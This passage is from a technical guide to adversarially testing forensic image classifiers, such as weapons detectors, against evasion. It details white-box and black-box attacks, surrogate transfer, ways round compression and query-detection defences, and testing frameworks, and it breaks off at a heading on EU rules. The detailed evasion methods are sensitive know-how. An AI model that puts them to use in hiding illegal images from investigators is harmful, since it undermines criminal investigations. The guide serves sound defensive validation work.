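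For projected gradient descent, the tester also chooses a step size, a number of steps and a number of restarts from new random points. The steps should add up to well over ε, so that the search can reach the edge of the budget and then move along it. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 with an ε of 8 for colour photos, and 40 steps of 0.01 with an ε of 0.3 for digits. Restarts help when a search gets stuck. On the digits, their resistant network's accuracy was 93.2 percent against one start of 40 steps, 90.4 percent against 20 starts of 40 steps each, and 89.3 percent against 20 starts of 100 steps each. In a worst-case test, a photo should count as misclassified if any start succeeds.

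A sensible way to choose the number of steps and restarts is to double both until the attack success rate stops rising. Even then, a low rate can be misleading, because some models have gradients that do not lead the search to existing adversarial examples. This problem is called gradient masking.

### Common mistakes

Attack software usually treats pixel values as decimals, but an ordinary image file stores them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding can undo the attack. The smallest successful change to the pistol photo moves each pixel by just over 5.1 steps. Saving the file rounds every change to 5 steps, the logit rises back to about 0.04, and the classifier flags the pistol again.

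*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) tested 20 open-source attack tools and found that 14 succeeded less often once their results were converted into valid images. The gap exceeded 50 percent for eight of the tools, and in the worst cases the success rate fell from 100 percent to 10 percent. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that attacks that stop just past the boundary between two classes are especially vulnerable, because rounding can move the image back across it. A fast gradient sign attack at exactly 8/255 avoids the problem because it moves every pixel by a whole number of steps.

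If rounding weakens the attack, Carlini and Wagner search for single pixel values to adjust. *DMS* (2024) instead proposes rounding each value in the direction that the gradient indicates. In the example, this gives 6 steps per pixel, and the probability falls to about 0.41. Phones commonly save photos as JPEG files, whose compression alters the values further. The tester should therefore save each picture in the format that the suspect would have used, reopen the file, and count a success only if the reopened picture still fools the model.

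Resizing causes a similar error. A phone photo may have 12 million pixels, while the model inside a program may take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. If the tester perturbs a small picture and passes it directly to the model, the test omits the resizing that every seized photo goes through. If the tester perturbs the full-size photo without accounting for resizing, much of the change may vanish. For example, a program that shrinks pictures by averaging blocks of four pixels will erase a perturbation that raises two pixels in each block by 8 steps and lowers the other two by 8.

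The tester can account for resizing by treating it as part of the classifier. If r(x) is the shrunken picture, the tester computes the gradient of L(r(x), y) with respect to the original x, so that the search favours changes that survive the shrinking. Programs shrink pictures in different ways, and a perturbation made for one method may fail on another. If the developer will not say which method the product uses, the tester can try several.

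Rounding and resizing errors make a classifier look weaker than it is, because the tester counts attacks that would fail once saved as real files, while stopping the search too early makes it look stronger. Suppose a tester allows each pixel to change by 8 steps but runs only ten iterations of half a step each, so no pixel can change by more than 5 steps. The pistol photo ends at a probability of 0.51, and the tester records that the classifier withstood an attack at ε = 8/255, although using all 8 steps would have lowered the probability to 0.24.

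*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) tested networks whose weights take only two values. Training on adversarial examples seemed to help them considerably when the attack ran for 10 to 100 iterations, but the benefit disappeared at 1,000. Faulty attack code can also make a model look more robust than it is. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares attacks under an equal limit on computation, reports implementation problems that keep many of them from finding better solutions or from running at all. If a model resists an attack surprisingly well, the tester should repeat the test with a different implementation of the attack before trusting the result.

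### Why networks are vulnerable

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) acknowledge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Early researchers attributed them to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks or the quirks of individual models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear, so small changes add up much as they do in the invented classifier.

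"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes adversarial examples to networks behaving almost linearly, and several of its results support this. An attack that assumes linearity worked on many networks. As the size of the change (ε) along the gradient direction increased, the wrong label persisted over a wide range, which would be surprising if adversarial examples were isolated points. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. A model that averaged the outputs of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1 percent of the examples made against it, which counts against the idea that quirks of individual networks are to blame.

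*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption directly. Many networks divide their inputs into a very large number of small regions, and the output is exactly linear within each one. A picture and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. However, Carlini and Wagner followed the logit of the target class from original images to adversarial ones and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results are probably compatible, because a line made of many short segments with similar slopes can look almost straight from end to end. The linear explanation would then describe the overall change in the score fairly well without being strictly true of the network.

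Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that models rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can disrupt. Suppose most of the weapon photos in a training set came from online shops that used the same image compression. A classifier could learn to identify weapons by the faint texture that compression leaves, and it would label similar photos correctly until someone removed the texture.

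In the best-known experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered images to make a model assign them a wrong label, then trained a new model on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new model still classified unaltered images correctly. This is strong evidence that perturbations contain patterns useful for classification, even though people see only noise. But it does not explain how a network represents those patterns.

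Gorton and Lewis propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature, so that their combined effect on it is large.

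To test this, they trained small artificial networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether more robust versions had less superposition, and they had to infer the amount. The result agreed with their explanation, but it does not establish that superposition makes real classifiers vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and presents this as an addition to the older explanations.

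*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect superposition with non-robust features, using the same kind of small network. Of 100 artificial features, 30 were strong and 70 weak, and Elimadi treated the weak ones as non-robust. Networks trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly those 70 at all four settings tested. This result may be partly due to the design. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the permitted size of the attack depended on the size of the whole input, so an attack could easily overwhelm a weak feature. Elimadi concedes that the set-up only approximates the original idea and proposes testing real networks next.

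## Making test inputs for a closed product

A laboratory that buys its evidence classifier usually cannot inspect the model, so the tester can submit pictures and read the results but has no weights from which to compute a gradient. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) classifies 164 attacks on image classifiers partly by whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final picture, and by how much the target reveals. A classifier may return only a label, the scores of the top few categories, or every score.

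A tester can usually query a forensic program installed on the laboratory's own computer as many times as they have time for. Suya and colleagues describe a similar case where a model runs on the attacker's own hardware but encryption hides its parameters.

### Attacking a surrogate model

An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a model it was not made for. To test the program that sorted the handgun seller's photos, the tester could train several public image classifiers further to recognise weapons and use them as surrogates. The tester then uses the surrogates and a white-box method such as projected gradient descent to perturb pistol photos, saves the results as ordinary files, and runs each one through the program once. Making the pictures requires no queries to the program, so the test matches the position of a suspect who gets a single attempt and never sees the result.

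The attack works only if the surrogate and the product separate weapons from other objects in similar ways. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) notes that attacks on a substitute usually need much larger changes and succeed less often. To improve the success rate, the tester can attack an ensemble of surrogates together, so that the search favours changes that fool all of them. Randomly resizing or shifting the picture at each step also makes the perturbation depend less on the quirks of one model. The tester can then try the finished pictures on a surrogate left out of the ensemble. If they rarely fool that model, they will probably not fool the product either.

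A low success rate may mean that the product resists such perturbations, or that the surrogates are too different from it. The tester should report the rate as a minimum, since better surrogates might raise it. The rate also depends on how long each attack runs. Researchers often compare transfer attacks after an equal number of steps, but Suya and colleagues found that some succeed more often when each gets equal time, because their steps are quicker.

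### Searching with scores

If the program displays a score, the tester can change the picture, see whether the score falls, and keep the changes that help. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) gives the usual formal version. The attacker has a perturbation budget and a query budget n, and tries to reduce a margin that is positive while the label is correct. For a weapons category with threshold t, the margin is s(x′) − t, where s(x′) is the changed picture's score. The attack succeeds if the margin falls below zero within n queries.

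The simplest method estimates the gradient one colour value at a time. The tester raises a value slightly and queries the program, lowers it and queries again, then estimates the slope from the difference between the two scores. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries. Later methods need fewer queries because they change many values at once in random patterns.

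Other methods work without estimating gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), for example, changes square patches at random positions. On ImageNet, it needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than a recent competitor. Gradient masking does not affect it, and on some standard benchmarks it succeeded more often than white-box attacks, so it is worth running even on a model that the tester can inspect.

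According to *Blacklight* (2020), even the most efficient query attacks need thousands of queries per adversarial example. Other researchers have reported high success rates with fewer than 1,000. Real cloud services have been harder to fool than research models, so a tester should probably plan for several thousand queries per picture.

Score-based search fails when small changes to the input don't change the displayed score. In the invented 10,000-pixel classifier, moving one pixel by 8 steps changes the pistol's probability by about 0.003 percentage points. A program that rounds to whole percentages would show 88 percent before and after. Online services can also limit queries or look for suspicious ones. Nearly all the queries in a score-based attack are slight variations of the same picture, and *Blacklight* uses this similarity to detect them.

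### Searching with labels alone

Some programs show only whether they flagged a picture. If such a program confidently flags a photo of a pistol, small changes to the photo leave the label the same, so the tester learns nothing from them. Label-based search therefore usually starts from a picture that already gets the desired label and moves it towards the original.

The tester can blend the pistol photo with a harmless photo that the program does not flag. The label changes somewhere between the two, and halving the interval ten times locates that point to within about a thousandth of the distance. The blend may still look mostly like the harmless photo, so the tester tries small changes to it and keeps those that let the blend move closer to the pistol photo without being flagged. If the search stops too early, the result may not plainly show a handgun, and the tester should not count it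 as a missed item.

Searching with only the label usually takes more queries than searching with scores, although the gap has narrowed. Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, report needing 10 to 20 times fewer queries than the best earlier methods, with 2 to 10 times the success rate. More information does not always produce a stronger attack. Suya and colleagues' new attack for classifiers that return the top few scores did worse than existing attacks that used only the label.

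With an installed program, waiting time may matter more than the number of queries. If each import takes three minutes, a search of 1,000 rounds takes 50 hours. The tester can include one candidate for each of 200 photos in every import, so that 200 searches take little longer than one. Starting the search from pictures made on a surrogate model can also shorten it, and Suya and colleagues call this a hybrid attack.

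### A commercial service tested in 2018

In *Enabling Trust in Deep Learning Models*, Kuppa, Grzonkowski and Lekhac (2018) built an Adversary Testing Framework for closed models and ran it against Image Analyzer. Forensic and security companies used this commercial service to flag pictures of weapons, pornography, drugs, gore and terrorism. The study tested the models behind a web interface in 2018, and the provider advertised frequent updates, so the results cannot be used to predict how any current product would perform.

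The framework first measured how the service reacted to noise and compression, recorded its errors, and chose an attack that suited the query limit. It then made the pictures with seven surrogate models. For each photo, it estimated which pixels mattered most to each surrogate and concentrated on those that mattered to several.

The researchers took 400 photos of assault rifles from ImageNet's training data and used the service's default threshold of 50 percent. They measured the attack's success rate, the size of the change and the number of queries. They also counted errors, since an administrator who noticed a series of them might suspect an attack. Test accounts allowed 10,000 queries, and the team configured its framework to use fewer than 1,000.

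Four standard attacks on the surrogates got 2 to 17 percent of the pictures past the service, not counting runs that ended in errors. The framework's pictures got past it 84 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the surrogate. The team also compared the framework with two score-based methods, using ε = 32 on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Method | Attack success rate | Queries | Pictures that caused a service error |
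|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences (one value at a time) | 18% | more than 10,000 | 72% |
| Gradient estimation | 55% | 7,600 | 45% |
| Adversary Testing Framework | 97% | 856 | 3% |

The paper does not make clear whether the 856 queries were for each picture or for the whole set. If they were for each picture, 400 pictures would need about 342,000 queries, far above the limit for one account. If they were for the whole set, each picture received only about two. The comparison may also favour the framework, because the team ran the standard attacks with default settings and left tuning for later. An ε of 32 allows changes that a person could easily see.

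Attacked pictures often caused errors, while a picture of random noise did not. The team suspected that the service had detected the attacks but could not recover the correct label. A forensic program that fails to process a file may also leave it unreviewed, so a tester should record such errors separately from wrong labels.

### Transfer between image-forensics networks

Image Analyzer recognised objects, whereas image-forensics networks look for traces of editing. Attacks on forensics networks often transfer poorly. Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) studied networks that detect two edits in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*: shrinking a photo to 80 percent of its size, and median filtering, which smooths a photo by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. They made adversarial examples on one network and tried them on another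 that differed in its training photos, architecture or both.

In 26 of 32 combinations of attack and network pair, the attack fooled the second network at most 18 percent of the time. In the other six, it succeeded at least 69 percent of the time. The team concluded that adversarial examples in image forensics generally do not transfer. For median filtering, a strong version of the repeated sign attack transferred 80 to 94 percent of the time in all four network pairs, though it left visible marks in smooth areas. For resizing, the same attack transferred 69 percent of the time from a network trained on one photo collection to a network trained on another, but only 0.2 percent of the time in the opposite direction.

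Attacks can fail on a second network partly because common attack software stops just past the first network's boundary, so a slightly different boundary in the second is enough to undo the attack. In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) kept altering each picture until the wrong label's score led by a chosen margin. In one median-filtering test, this raised the share of attacks that also fooled the second network from 8.4 to 91.2 percent, while the typical change per pixel grew from about 0.1 to 1 on a 255-step scale. A larger margin did not always help. In one resizing test, success fell from 85.2 to 80.4 percent as the margin increased from 80 to 100, possibly because some pictures changed so much that the second network classified them correctly again. In another resizing test, success never rose much above 20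 percent.

The choice of classes also matters. In *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao and Stamm (2021) trained three versions of each network with the same architecture and training data but different labels. The first separated unaltered from manipulated images. The second identified the type of edit (noise, blur or median filtering), for four classes in total, and the third also identified the edit's settings, for sixteen. The attacker's goal was to have every edited image classified as "unaltered", a class in all three versions.

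The repeated sign attack succeeded on average 87 to 98 percent of the time against the version it was made for, but never against the other versions, in any of six architectures. Attacks from a generative network trained to make edited pictures resemble unaltered ones transferred slightly better, succeeding on average 4.5 to 25.9 percent of the time. Changing the classes changes which differences a network must learn, and so where it draws the boundary around "unaltered". That may not fully explain why the sign attack never transferred. Its perturbation may also have resembled added noise, one of the edits the networks had learned to detect, but Zhao and Stamm did not test this.

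Secrecy is not a reliable defence, despite these failures. In *A Transferable Anti-Forensic Attack on Forensic CNNs Using A Generative Adversarial Network*, Zhao, Chen and Stamm (2021) trained a generator against an ensemble of surrogates with different architectures and class definitions. When they knew the target's architecture but not its training photos, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time on average, compared with 45 percent for a generator trained on one surrogate. When they did not know the architecture either, it succeeded 76 percent of the time on average, ranging from 3 to 99 percent across individual networks. They still knew which edits the target was meant to detect, and they saved the attacked pictures in a lossless format. The experiments took about 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, which is a lot for one suspect but feasible for a developer or a research group.

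Researchers have not established why transfer in image forensics differs from transfer between ordinary object classifiers. One plausible reason is that two models trained on different photos of pistols must both learn something about the shape of a pistol, whereas a forensic network relies on faint traces that vary with the camera, the compression and the exact edit. The difference between the two directions in Barni and colleagues' resizing test fits this explanation. But Carlini and Farid got perturbations to transfer between detectors of AI-generated images, so transfer is not poor in every forensic task. Public object classifiers are probably reasonable surrogates for testing a weapons category. A tester studying a detector of edits should train several surrogates with different class definitions before drawing any conclusion from a failed transfer.

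### Compression, resizing, screenshots and printing

A perturbation that works in the tester's file may disappear after someone sends, prints or photographs the picture. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by coefficients that stand for coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for fine patterns. For example, if a coefficient is 40 and its step size is 20, compression removes a perturbation that raises the coefficient to 46, because it rounds 46 back to 40. It enlarges a perturbation that raises the coefficient to 52, because it rounds 52 up to 60.

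Shrinking a picture can also erase fine patterns, but it tends to preserve broad ones. A screenshot usually combines both effects, because the device resizes the photo to fit the screen and then encodes it again. Printing and rephotographing also change the colour, lighting, angle and sharpness. Kurakin and colleagues showed with phone-camera photos that some perturbations survive even this, but an attack designed without accounting for such processing is likely to lose much of its effect.

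Athalye and colleagues proposed a general solution in 2018, called expectation over transformation. The tester lists the processing that the picture might undergo and searches for a perturbation that works well on average across the list. For an attack that aims at any wrong label, this means choosing δ to maximise

E[L(t(x + δ), y)], subject to E[‖t(x + δ) − t(x)‖ₚ] ≤ ε,

where t is a transformation drawn at random from the list, and E is the average over such draws. At each step, the tester might draw 20 transformations, such as different JPEG qualities and sizes, compute the gradient through each on a surrogate, and move the picture in the average direction. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, so the tester replaces it with a smooth approximation during the search and uses real compression for the final check.

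In an invented case, the pistol photo has a logit of 2.0 and the threshold is 0. An ordinary perturbation lowers the logit by 3.1 in the original file, but by only 1.0 after resizing and 0.6 after compression, so the program misses the original file and flags both processed copies. A perturbation made with averaging might lower the logit by 2.4, 2.3 and 2.2, in the same order. It is less effective on the original file, but the program misses all three versions. An average success rate can hide a failure on one kind of processing, so the tester should report the rate for each kind separately.

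Researchers have used related methods to make printed stickers that fooled a road-sign classifier when the signs were filmed from a moving car. Authenticity checks are harder to fool this way, because printing or displaying a picture leaves new traces that the detector may recognise. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues added those traces to the list of transformations and fooled a face-authentication system that checked for photos of photos.

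The list should follow the file's likely history. A photo that the seller altered and left on the phone goes through one save and whatever resizing the forensic program does. A photo that a buyer received through a messaging app may have been compressed further. Adding printing to the list when nobody would print the picture makes the search harder and may make the risk look smaller than it is.

### Choosing a method

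After trying simple edits, which need no model, the tester should choose a method according to what the program reveals.

| What the tester can do | Method | Queries to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Run the finished pictures once | Transfer from an ensemble of varied surrogates | One per picture |
| Run pictures repeatedly and see only labels | Transfer first, then label-based search on the photos that the program still flags | Thousands per picture |
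| Run pictures repeatedly and see scores that respond to small changes | Transfer first, then score-based search on the photos that the program still flags | Up to several thousand per picture |
| Run pictures repeatedly and see scores too coarse to respond | Treat the program as one that shows only labels | Thousands per picture |

If time allows only a few dozen queries per picture, the tester should use them to compare surrogates and simple edits, because a search will probably not finish. If the file will be processed further, the tester should average over that processing while making the pictures on surrogates, because averaging over 20 transformations during a search on the product itself would multiply the number of queries by 20.

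The tester should label a search on the current release as a worst case, because no suspect in the threat model can see that release's scores. If the search succeeds on photos where transfer failed, the surrogates were probably a poor match for the product, and the failed transfer is not evidence that the product resists attack.

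## Testing frameworks and the steps of a routine test

Testers seldom have to program attacks themselves, because researchers have published most of them as free software. The table lists what a tester supplies to each of the main frameworks and what the framework returns. The last two entries are written guides, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security.

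| Framework | What the tester supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | a model, or a function that queries one; labelled pictures; an attack and its settings | altered pictures |
| Foolbox | a model; labelled pictures; an attack and one or more budgets | altered pictures, and whether each one succeeded at each budget |
| AutoAttack | a function that returns logits; labelled pictures; a norm and ε | altered pictures, and the model's accuracy on them |
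| Dioptra | models, data and code, with a file describing the experiment | results, with a saved copy of what produced them |
| NIST AI 100-2 | nothing to run | names and definitions of attacks and defences |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | nothing to run | descriptions of tests for a person to carry out |

### Attack libraries

IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (ART) covers adversarial examples, poisoning, copying a model through queries, and attacks on the privacy of training data. IBM started the project and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. To test a closed forensic program, a tester can write a function that submits a picture and reads the result, then run ART's query-based attacks through that function. Foolbox focuses on adversarial examples, and *Foolbox native* (2020) presents it as well suited to comparing models built in different programming frameworks.

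Foolbox is out of date. *AdvSecureNet* (2024) counted 60 attacks in ART and 31 in Foolbox, and listed Foolbox as no longer maintained. In June 2026, the open-source project tracker Ecosyste.ms showed no commits to Foolbox in the past year and no release in more than two years. According to its entry on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, the developers test Foolbox with PyTorch 1.10.1, a 2021 version of a common neural network framework, so a recent model may not run without extra work.

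ART is better maintained. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* dates ART's latest version, 1.20.1, to July 2025. The previous release added support for recent object detectors, but NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* notes that it also dropped two older frameworks and the attacks that worked only in them. A laboratory that upgrades may therefore be unable to repeat an old test. More than a third of recent downloads were of older versions, so two test reports that name ART may describe different code.

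Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw in one component of ART, through version 1.20.1, that lets a malicious model file run code when someone loads it. Testers often download surrogate models from strangers, so they should open them on a computer with no connection to casework.

An attack with the same name can perform very differently in two libraries. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, scoring each by how close it came to the best result any of them found. One attack, Auto-PGD, scored 90.9 percent in the AdvLib library and 26 percent in ART. *AttackBench* traces the difference to the number of random starting points, which was 5 in ART and 1 in the other version. Every attack had the same limit on computation, so five starts presumably left too little for each search.

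### AutoAttack

Developers of defences have often overestimated their models' robustness because they tested them with badly tuned attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove the need for tuning with AutoAttack, a suite that runs four attacks with fixed settings.

Two of the four attacks are forms of Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. At each check, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far if fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. The third attack searches for the smallest successful change. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per picture.

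The two Auto-PGD searches use different losses. One is the ordinary training loss, whose gradient can vanish when a model is very confident. Croce and Hein designed the other, the difference of logits ratio, to avoid this:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change this loss, but it would push the model's probability for the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The ordinary loss would then give the search no direction.

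Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, accuracy under attack was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. The project page, Croce and Hein's *AutoAttack* (2020), lists one model whose reported accuracy of 71.2 percent fell to 1.35 percent under AutoAttack.

The standard version of AutoAttack does not fit most evidence classifiers. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn, using a form of the new loss that needs at least four logits, but a weapons detector may have only one. It also counts a success when the highest-scoring class changes, but a forensic program flags a file whenever any category passes its threshold. A tester can adapt the program's output by giving AutoAttack two artificial logits. The first is the largest value of zₖ(x) − τₖ across the categories, as in the loss for tools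 with several thresholds, and the second is always 0. The first is therefore higher exactly when the program would flag the file. The tester then runs only the attacks that work with two classes, which are Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss, the untargeted smallest-change search and Square Attack.

AutoAttack's code has not changed since May 2024, but researchers still use it, including in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Its fixed settings make results comparable across years, but they also let a developer build a defence that resists AutoAttack's four attacks and little else. Its creators, Croce and Hein, call it a "minimal test". The Ecosyste.ms description of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, presents adaptive attacks as complementary to AutoAttack.

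### Test platforms and guides

Dioptra organises and records experiments. The tester adds attacks as plugins, often from existing Python packages, and combines them with models and data in a short text file. NIST's *Why Dioptra* explains that defences are hard to evaluate by hand because there are so many possible combinations of attack, defence, model and dataset. NIST's *Dioptra* says that the platform keeps a full history of experiments and takes snapshots so that others can reproduce them. The document also lists auditing and testing during acquisition among the intended uses, so the platform suits a laboratory deciding whether to buy a classifier.

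Dioptra left its early "alpha" stage in July 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, and NIST still maintains it. Version 1.1.0 came out in February 2026 (PyPI, 2026). It has user accounts, but NIST describes access controls as "coming soon". Until they arrive, a laboratory should probably keep sensitive pictures off an installation it shares with others.

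A newer framework, *Auto-ART* (2026), advertises more than 50 attacks and a mapping of results to NIST, OWASP and EU requirements. It appears to be one researcher's project. A laboratory should check any such mapping against the requirements themselves.

NIST AI 100-2, last updated in March 2025, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers adversarial examples under the name "evasion". Its vocabulary is useful for writing a threat model, but it sets no test procedure or pass mark. NIST is also drawing on it for planned security controls, including a set for predictive AI, a category that covers image classifiers.

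OWASP published the first version of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025. The guide resembles a work plan, with separate tests for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. Its model tests include evasion. The guide covers software in general, so a forensic tester has to add the steps that handling evidence requires.

### Before the first attack

A routine test begins with the tester turning off automatic updates so that the tool stays the same throughout. The tester also records the product version, the model version if the developer gives one, the threshold, the active categories, and the computer's graphics hardware and drivers. The tester then runs the same pictures twice to check whether the scores repeat exactly. If they don't, the tester needs to know how much they vary before attributing a changed score to an attack. An online service can change during the test,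 so the tester should submit the same 50 unaltered pictures at the start and the end and compare the results.

The next step is to choose test data that the laboratory may lawfully hold, copy and alter. Staged photos and openly licensed pictures are the safest choice. Photos from closed cases contain personal data, so a tester should not upload them to an outside service. A laboratory without specific legal authority to hold child abuse material must not collect or generate any for a test, and should leave that category to a body that has it. The software contract can also restrict testing. JD Supra's *AI Testing* advises users to check the contract first, and to consider running the test software locally to avoid sharing the model with a third party.

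The test pictures should resemble those in casework, including dim rooms, screenshots and photos compressed by a messaging app. Two people should label them independently. The tester uses some of the pictures to choose attack settings and keeps the rest for the final run, because settings tuned on particular photos tend to work better on those photos than on others.

The tester then records a clean baseline by running every unaltered picture through the tool. In a hypothetical test, a laboratory's final set has 400 staged handgun photos, and the tool flags 380. The other 20 are ordinary errors, so the laboratory reports them but measures the attacks only on the 380. The laboratory also runs several thousand harmless pictures, because a tool that flagged nearly everything would miss few handguns but be useless for triage.

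Before any attack, the tester degrades the photos in ordinary ways as a control. The tester saves them again as JPEG files, shrinks them slightly, and adds random noise as large as the perturbations planned for the attack. If these changes already make the tool miss many handguns, the tool is fragile in general, and that may explain much of a later attack's success.

### From weak attacks to strong ones

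Before attacking the tool, the tester should check the attack software on a public model with a known result. Croce and Hein's page lists one network that classifies 87.0 percent of CIFAR-10 photos correctly, but only 49.3 percent under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. If that network still classifies 65 percent correctly under the tester's attack, the tester should find the fault before using the attack on anything else.

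The tester then runs the attacks that the threat model calls for, from simple edits to searches that use the most information about the tool. The invented laboratory gets these results on its 380 photos:

| What the laboratory did to the photos | Still flagged | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Saved them again as JPEG | 376 | 1% |
| Added random noise of up to 8 steps per colour value | 374 | 2% |
| Darkened them heavily | 334 | 12% |
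| Perturbed them on surrogates, ε = 8/255 | 289 | 24% |
| Perturbed them by searching on the previous release, ε = 8/255 | 205 | 46% |

With the same limit on how much each colour value could change, the surrogate attack hid 91 photos and random noise hid only 6, so sensitivity to noise does not explain the attack's success. The darkening result is arguably the most worrying for casework, because any suspect with a phone could darken a photo.

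Starting with weak attacks saves time, since an afternoon of simple edits may reveal a flaw serious enough to report to the developer immediately. The sequence also helps expose mistakes. A search with access to the model should normally do at least as well as random noise, and if it does worse, the most likely explanation is an error in the test. The tester should still finish the sequence after an early success, because a fix for dark photos may not protect against perturbations.

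### Confirming failures in the full product

So far the tester may have taken shortcuts, such as querying the model directly or importing a folder of loose pictures. But an examiner works with the whole product, which may also compare files with databases of known material, group similar pictures, or show them in other categories. To confirm the failures, the tester copies the altered photos to a test phone, acquires and hashes the phone's data as in a real case, and processes the data with the laboratory's usual settings. The tester does the same with the unaltered versions on a separate test phone, so that the product cannot group an altered photo with its original.

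Suppose the laboratory does this with the 175 photos that the strongest attack hid. The product leaves 160 of them unflagged in every category, puts 9 in another category that examiners open, and fails to import 6. The confirmed loss is 160 of 380, or 42 percent, and the laboratory lists the import failures separately. Someone who has not seen the originals should look at the 160 photos, and the laboratory should leave out of the count any in which that person cannot recognise a handgun.

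The record has to allow another person to repeat the test. It should contain:

- the frozen settings and the versions of all attack software;
- the cryptographic hash of every original and altered file;
- each file's score and label before and after the change;
- the random seeds, which are the starting values for the software's random choices;
- every error, interruption and excluded file, with the reason.

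AutoAttack uses a new random seed for each attack unless the tester fixes one, and it writes a log only if the tester requests it. The laboratory should label the altered files clearly and store them away from casework so that nobody mistakes them for evidence.

### When to test again

No published rule appears to set how often a laboratory should repeat an adversarial test. A sensible schedule is to run the full routine whenever the developer changes the model and at least once a year otherwise, because attacks improve even when the tool stays the same. Other reasons to repeat the test are a changed threshold, a new category, different image-processing software or graphics hardware, a newly published attack on similar tools, and an unexplained missed item in a real case.

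Between full tests, the laboratory can run a few hundred stored pictures, altered and unaltered, through every minor release. If the results change but the release notes mention no new model, the laboratory should ask the developer why. A good result on the old adversarial examples is weak evidence of improvement, because the tester made those examples for the earlier version. A slight shift in the classifier's decision boundary can stop them from working while leaving the new version just as vulnerable to fresh ones.

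### What forensic standards ask for

Laboratories already do forensic validation, a documented check that a method performs as required for casework. Validation mostly measures performance on the inputs a laboratory expects. A classifier can therefore do well in validation but badly in an adversarial test, which looks for inputs on which the classifier fails.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard that accreditation bodies use to assess testing laboratories. It requires a laboratory to validate methods it developed itself or uses outside their intended scope, and to determine the effect of later changes. It suggests several validation techniques, including testing a method's robustness by varying controlled parameters, but its examples come from physical measurement, such as incubator temperature. The standard does not call for tests with inputs designed to deceive the method, but it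 does require validation to be as extensive as the application needs. An assessor could reasonably argue that a tool which reads files under a suspect's control therefore needs an adversarial test.

NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme writes specifications for functions such as disk imaging, write blocking and the recovery of deleted files, then tests named products on data with known contents. These tests resemble the clean baseline in the routine. The specifications do not require adversarial examples, and the programme's approach suits functions with one correct output better than it suits classifiers, which are expected to make some errors.

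SOLVE-IT, a knowledge base that Hargreaves, van Beek and Casey proposed in 2025, lists forensic techniques with their known weaknesses and ways to reduce them. A laboratory can use it as a checklist when planning a validation, though it does not specify tests. It still covers little about deliberate deception. It listed 34 weaknesses for questioning case data with an AI prompt. Breitinger and colleagues found that none concerned evidence altered before acquisition to manipulate the AI, so they contributed four for language models.

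### The EU's robustness requirement

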